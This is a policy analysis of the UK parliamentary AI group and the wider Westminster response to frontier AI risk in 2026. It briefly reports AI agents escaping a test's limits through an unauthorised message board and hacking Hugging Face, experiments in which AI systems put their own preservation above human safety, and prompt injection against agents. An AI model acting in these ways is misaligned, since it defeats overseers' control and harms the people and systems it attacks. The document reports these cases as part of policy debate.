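Most of the published opinion about the group comes from people involved in it. The University of Sheffield publicised the group's May 2026 meeting because one of its academics was speaking. The law firm CMS has been one of the group's regular funders, and Bhatti was a guest. Participants are good sources on who attended and what they discussed, but they have little reason to ask whether the meeting changed anything and some reason to suggest that it did.

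Independent scholars and journalists do not seem to have examined the group's effect on UK AI policy. The press has taken more interest in who funds APPGs than in what they achieve. This lack of coverage does not prove that the group has failed, since an informal group could do useful work for years without anyone outside Westminster writing about it.

### A select committee report for comparison

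Formal reports are much easier to track, as one from the Joint Committee on Human Rights shows. In July 2025 the committee began an inquiry into whether existing law was enough to protect human rights from the effects of AI. It received more than 70 pieces of written evidence and held ten sessions with witnesses, including the AI minister. It published its report on 14 September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted twenty recommendations.

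The main proposals were for an AI Bill and a single, independent regulator with the power to punish wrongdoing. According to *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights' announcement of its report, the Bill would ban some uses of AI outright, require advance approval for other high-risk uses and make companies disclose when AI was significantly affecting people. It would also put duties on AI developers, because current law mostly applies to the organisations that use AI systems.

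The committee wants stronger safeguards on automated decisions, and argues that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" should not count as meaningful human involvement. Sandra Wachter warned the APPG AI about this loophole in September 2017, but the group left her proposed amendments out of its recommendations. In January 2023 another Oxford academic, Michael Osborne, warned the Commons science committee about a "human dummy" who rubber-stamps a machine's decisions to get round the rules. Experts can take an idea to several parts of Parliament themselves, so the first body to hear it deserves no special credit if it is later taken up.

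The government had two months to reply to the human rights committee. It missed the 14 November deadline, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which representatives of ten organisations signed and the campaign group published on 1 December. The next day, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would seek international agreement on AI safeguards before introducing a dedicated law at home. Ministers hope to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to pursue that agreement, and the committee does not yet have its Bill.

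Despite its formal powers, the committee has had no more success with its main request than the APPG AI had with most of its own. Unlike with the APPG AI, however, outsiders can see what happened. They can read the evidence and recommendations, and they know when the government's response was due, so campaigners could complain to the prime minister when it was late.

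## What the group did about the risks of frontier AI

The APPG AI has published little about the risk of people losing control of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. It took up the subject at a meeting on 26 January 2026, then warned in a published finding against letting "speculative future risks" distract from present needs. Elsewhere in Parliament, some of its members have argued for tougher rules, including a co-chair less than three weeks before that meeting.

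### From the first meeting to the Bletchley summit

At its first meeting in 2017, the group decided to concentrate on "weak" AI, which left out the systems people worry about losing control of. None of the 25 calls for action in December 2017 concerns AI escaping human control. The closest is the demand that organisations answer for their algorithms' decisions, which grew out of worries about bias and unfair treatment. Concentrating on weak AI was defensible when no company had a general-purpose system to regulate.

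By November 2023, when the government hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the risks of frontier AI were a much harder subject to avoid. The clearest reference to the summit in the group's published record came three months later, when Zoe Webster of BT raised the summit's voluntary commitments with Saqib Bhatti. It is harder to establish what the group did in the weeks around the summit, because its archive is open only to people with a Pavilion account.

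### One block of questions in two years

The APPG AI's programme for 2026 and 2027 has fourteen evidence meetings, not counting joint events. Only the January 2026 meeting has a block of questions on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. That block, one of six for the evening, covers how to evaluate such systems, how to "align" them (make them do what people intend), and how countries could oversee frontier models together.

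A few other meetings cover topics close to the risks of frontier AI. The session on AI Growth Zones covers how the zones could adapt to AGI, which is a question about investment. The one on national security, due in September 2027, covers human oversight of autonomous weapons. A meeting on human autonomy in May 2027 is about how much control AI should have over people's daily decisions, but it focuses mainly on apps that nudge their users. The programme also lists "AI Safety, Standards & Ethical Governance" as a key area but gives no date for it.

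The group has the contacts to do more about the risks of frontier AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Future of Life Institute both sit on its advisory board, and either could suggest enough speakers for a full evening meeting.

### The meeting of 26 January 2026

Allison Gardner and Lord Clement-Jones chaired the January meeting, which had five speakers. The APPG AI published their prepared evidence and some of the discussion, but left out two important exchanges, on superintelligence and on whether the UK should have an AI bill. Both appear in *Yan LeCun in conversation with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the notes that the law firm CMS published four days after its representatives attended the meeting. CMS is not independent of the group, as it is a funder and board member, but it had no obvious reason to misreport what the speakers said.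 The last column of the table comes from its notes.

| Speaker | Organisation | Subject of evidence | Does the UK need an AI bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | AMI Labs; New York University | Future AI systems and open platforms | Yes, if it speeds up progress, for example on infrastructure; regulating the technology itself would do harm |
| Viv Kendon | University of Strathclyde | Quantum computing | Too early; work on standards and verification first |
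| Mihaela van der Schaar | University of Cambridge | AI in the NHS and clinical trials | Regulators must fully understand the technology; copy neither the US nor the EU |
| Bob De Caux | IFS, a business software company | AI agents in industry | No; regulate sector by sector |
| Mark Taylor | Osborne Clarke, a law firm | Synthetic data for training AI | No answer recorded |

LeCun was by far the best known of the five. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and had been chief AI scientist at Meta until about a month before the meeting.

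LeCun argues that language is simpler for a computer than the physical world, because a sentence is a sequence of separate symbols, while data from cameras and other sensors is messy. In his view, people see a machine handling language well and wrongly conclude that it is intelligent. He expects the systems of the next few years to be a different technology, able to deal with the physical world as generally as today's models deal with text, so he called it "very dangerous to extrapolate" from current systems to future ones.

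He concluded that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks, is nothing to worry about now. According to CMS, he compared worrying about it to worrying about turbojets in 1915. He said governments should regulate uses of AI that affect people's lives and leave research and development alone. He argued that rules on research would stop scientists from sharing their work, damage open-source AI, which anyone can adapt, and favour the largest companies, which can most easily afford to comply.

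LeCun's warning against extrapolation undermines his own conclusion. If the next systems will be very different from today's, today's weaknesses are poor evidence that the next ones will be harmless. The comparison with aviation also gives him little support, because the first jet aircraft flew in 1939, 24 years after 1915, whereas he told the meeting to expect a revolution in AI "over the next few years". A machine can also do serious damage without understanding the physical world. Computer code is a sequence of symbols too, and a machine that can write it well enough can break into a hospital's network.

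His point about large companies is better, because complicated rules do tend to suit firms with big legal departments. But that is a reason to write the rules carefully, perhaps exempting small developers and academic researchers, and it doesn't affect how soon dangerous systems will arrive.

LeCun also had a commercial interest in the answer. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), aims to build the systems that he expects to replace language models, and limits on research could slow it down. This interest does not settle whether he is right. He told the meeting about the company, and he had been sceptical of language models long before he founded it.

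### How the finding was reached

The APPG AI wrote in its findings that "most speakers" considered AGI and superintelligence longer-term concerns, and that the immediate priorities should be deployment, governance, reliability and economic impact. The report prints no support for the claim about most speakers. It omits LeCun's remark about turbojets, and neither the printed evidence nor CMS's notes give any other speaker's opinion on when superintelligence might arrive. Kendon talked about quantum computers and Taylor about synthetic data. The other speakers may have agreed with LeCun in the unpublished part of the discussion.

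The group also left out a remark by LeCun that would have complicated its advice. According to CMS, he said future AI systems would not be agents of today's kind, because those are too difficult to control. The first of the group's five priorities for the UK is to lead the world in deploying AI agents, including in healthcare, infrastructure and public services. Van der Schaar and De Caux had both argued for agents, so the group had some basis for this priority, but it should have told readers that its most eminent witness had doubts about controlling them.

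De Caux was more cautious than the recommendation suggests. He wanted every high-impact agent to have a named operator, records of its actions and a system for reporting incidents. He also warned about prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material an agent reads to trick it into a harmful action. The group's priorities include accountability and auditing but not incident reporting.

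The parliamentarians at the meeting took a less relaxed view than the one in the finding. One MP asked how they could avoid being "hoodwinked" and protect the human race, and whether agents might invent ways of communicating that people could not understand. Kendon replied that the problem was not new and that communication standards might deal with it. Van der Schaar thought that agents from different companies might be safer for that reason. A peer pointed out that the Lords had debated superintelligence twice in three weeks.

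### Would other speakers have produced another finding?

Different speakers would almost certainly have led to a different finding, because it is mainly a summary of what the speakers thought. None of the five works chiefly on the risks of frontier AI. The group could have invited someone from either of the two organisations on its board that do, or Bengio, who shared LeCun's prize but has reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the danger.

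Two of the speakers came from organisations with ties to the group. IFS has a seat on the advisory board, and Osborne Clarke helped pay for the secretariat until the previous October. Meta, LeCun's former employer, also has a seat on the board. These ties do not show that anyone chose the panel to play down the risks. The evening was supposed to cover subjects ranging from quantum computing to synthetic data, and the organisers may have wanted one expert on each. But five experts on other subjects cannot say much about the risks, and the group should not have drawn a conclusion about them from this panel.

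A panel of campaigners could have reached the opposite finding just as predictably. When the Joint Committee on Human Rights took evidence on superintelligence, it heard from Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who has written a book on the subject and is among the most pessimistic researchers in the field. Hearing LeCun and Yampolskiy together would have been more useful than hearing either alone.

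A better comparison is the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which published a report on AI safety, *Guardrails for growth*, on 18 November 2026. Five of the committee's eleven members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, are on the APPG AI's 2026 membership list. The committee concluded that frontier AI was advancing faster than anyone's ability to manage the risks, and that the UK had no legislative framework for it. It identified ten gaps, including the lack of any power to inspect models before release, to require companies to report incidents or to halt a deployment.

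Some of the same politicians therefore endorsed a very different conclusion when they heard other witnesses, had a professional staff and had to agree a text themselves. The comparison is imperfect because ten months separated the meeting from the report, and the news about AI during those months was alarming.

### What happened later in 2026

Van der Schaar and De Caux expected the next advances to come from agents, but agents became a pressing concern. In July, several OpenAI agents got round the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was close to what the MP had asked about in January. All the agents came from one company, so the incident does not test van der Schaar's idea that agents from different companies would be safer.

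LeCun's reassurance now looks unconvincing. Self (2026) reports in *Burnham* that the AI Security Institute warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter of 29 November that developers were using AI to help create new models and that this seemed to be speeding up progress. The institute saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. It also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might come only after the acceleration had begun, which is a strong argument against waiting for proof.

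LeCun had told parliamentarians that they did not need to worry yet. Ten months later, the government's own experts told the prime minister that there was already reason to worry, although the institute described itself as "highly uncertain" and its letter does not refute LeCun's view that language models understand the physical world poorly.

### What Clement-Jones told the Lords

On 8 January, eighteen days before he co-chaired the meeting, Clement-Jones told the House of Lords that the country needed "binding legislation with clear mandates, not advisory powers" before AGI or superintelligence arrived, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). He described a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic had detected in September 2025, in which attackers used AI agents. He also cited Bengio on AI systems that, in experiments, had put their own preservation above human safety, and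 the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the difficulty of keeping power over machines more powerful than people.

Lord Leong replied for the government. He said that some experts thought AGI was possible by 2030, and that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 frontier models. He added that the government would provide up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control. But he said that most AI should be regulated "at the point of use" by existing regulators. Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this gave developers of general AI systems "a free pass". Leong answered that AI had several layers, from infrastructure to models, and that the government was still working out which to regulate.

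Westminster Brief quotes another speaker, who complained that ministers had promised binding rules on the most powerful models and then stalled. The debate changed no policy, but unlike the January meeting, it put a minister's answer on the official record.

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, who had secured the debate, was on the APPG AI's membership list in 2025 but not in 2026. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP who attended the January meeting, had called in the Commons in December for wider regulation of AI and better enforcement, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). All three men spoke for themselves rather than for the group, and they may not agree with the finding it published in February. Clement-Jones had not persuaded the group to adopt his position, and its report does not mention that a co-chair held it.

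### Where else Parliament took up the question

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee shared the group's preference for nearer-term concerns. In February 2024 it finished its inquiry into large language models and concluded that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). It wanted more attention to opportunities and to near-term security and social risks. In its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (House of Lords, 2024), the committee also warned ministers about "regulatory capture", in which regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. LeCun made the same point two years later. The APPG AI's finding would have looked fairly ordinary in early 2024, but it was out of date by 2026.

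ControlAI, a campaign organisation, has lobbied more directly, asking individual MPs and peers to support binding rules on superintelligence. By September 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who was on the APPG AI's list in 2024, also had a bill to ban superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to support the ban. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes similar efforts in the United States.

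Considerably more people signed the letter than belong to the APPG AI, which lists 49 parliamentarians, including its officers. Signing a letter takes less effort than attending a two-hour meeting, but the letter showed the prime minister how many parliamentarians wanted a specific policy, which findings that nobody voted on cannot do.

On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for AI, about the Hugging Face incident. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. She also questioned how Matt Clifford could take a lobbying job at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. She gave Narayan two weeks to answer and said she would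 publish his reply. Her letter does not mention the APPG AI.

### The government's position

Ministers have taken the danger more seriously over time but have not legislated on it. As a junior minister, Narayan said that many experts took loss of control seriously, according to the House of Lords Library. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, a peer complained that the government was legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated" to do the same for AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In September, Narayan told Byrne's committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", without committing to any of them.

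The biggest change came on 30 November, when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of select committee chairs. He told them that more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported in November than in the previous six months combined (Liaison Committee, *Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2026). He also sent the committee a letter (Burnham, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*, 2026).

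*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office's announcement that day, sets out four "guardrails" that Burnham wants other countries to accept. People must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents, and independent experts must be able to check their work. AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of "bad actors". Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. At home he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and the Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defences.

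The announcement does not mention the APPG AI. Burnham told the MPs that his intervention had come from the AI Security Institute and conversations with AI companies and other leaders. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, wrote that his committee's report had set out many of the same principles a fortnight earlier. He has an interest in saying so, but the report and the announcement do overlap, especially on incident reporting and independent checks, and the timing fits. The APPG AI had heard De Caux ask for incident reporting in January but left it out of its priorities.

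Burnham's guardrails are proposals for an international agreement, which ministers plan to seek before they legislate in the UK. None of them yet binds companies in Britain.
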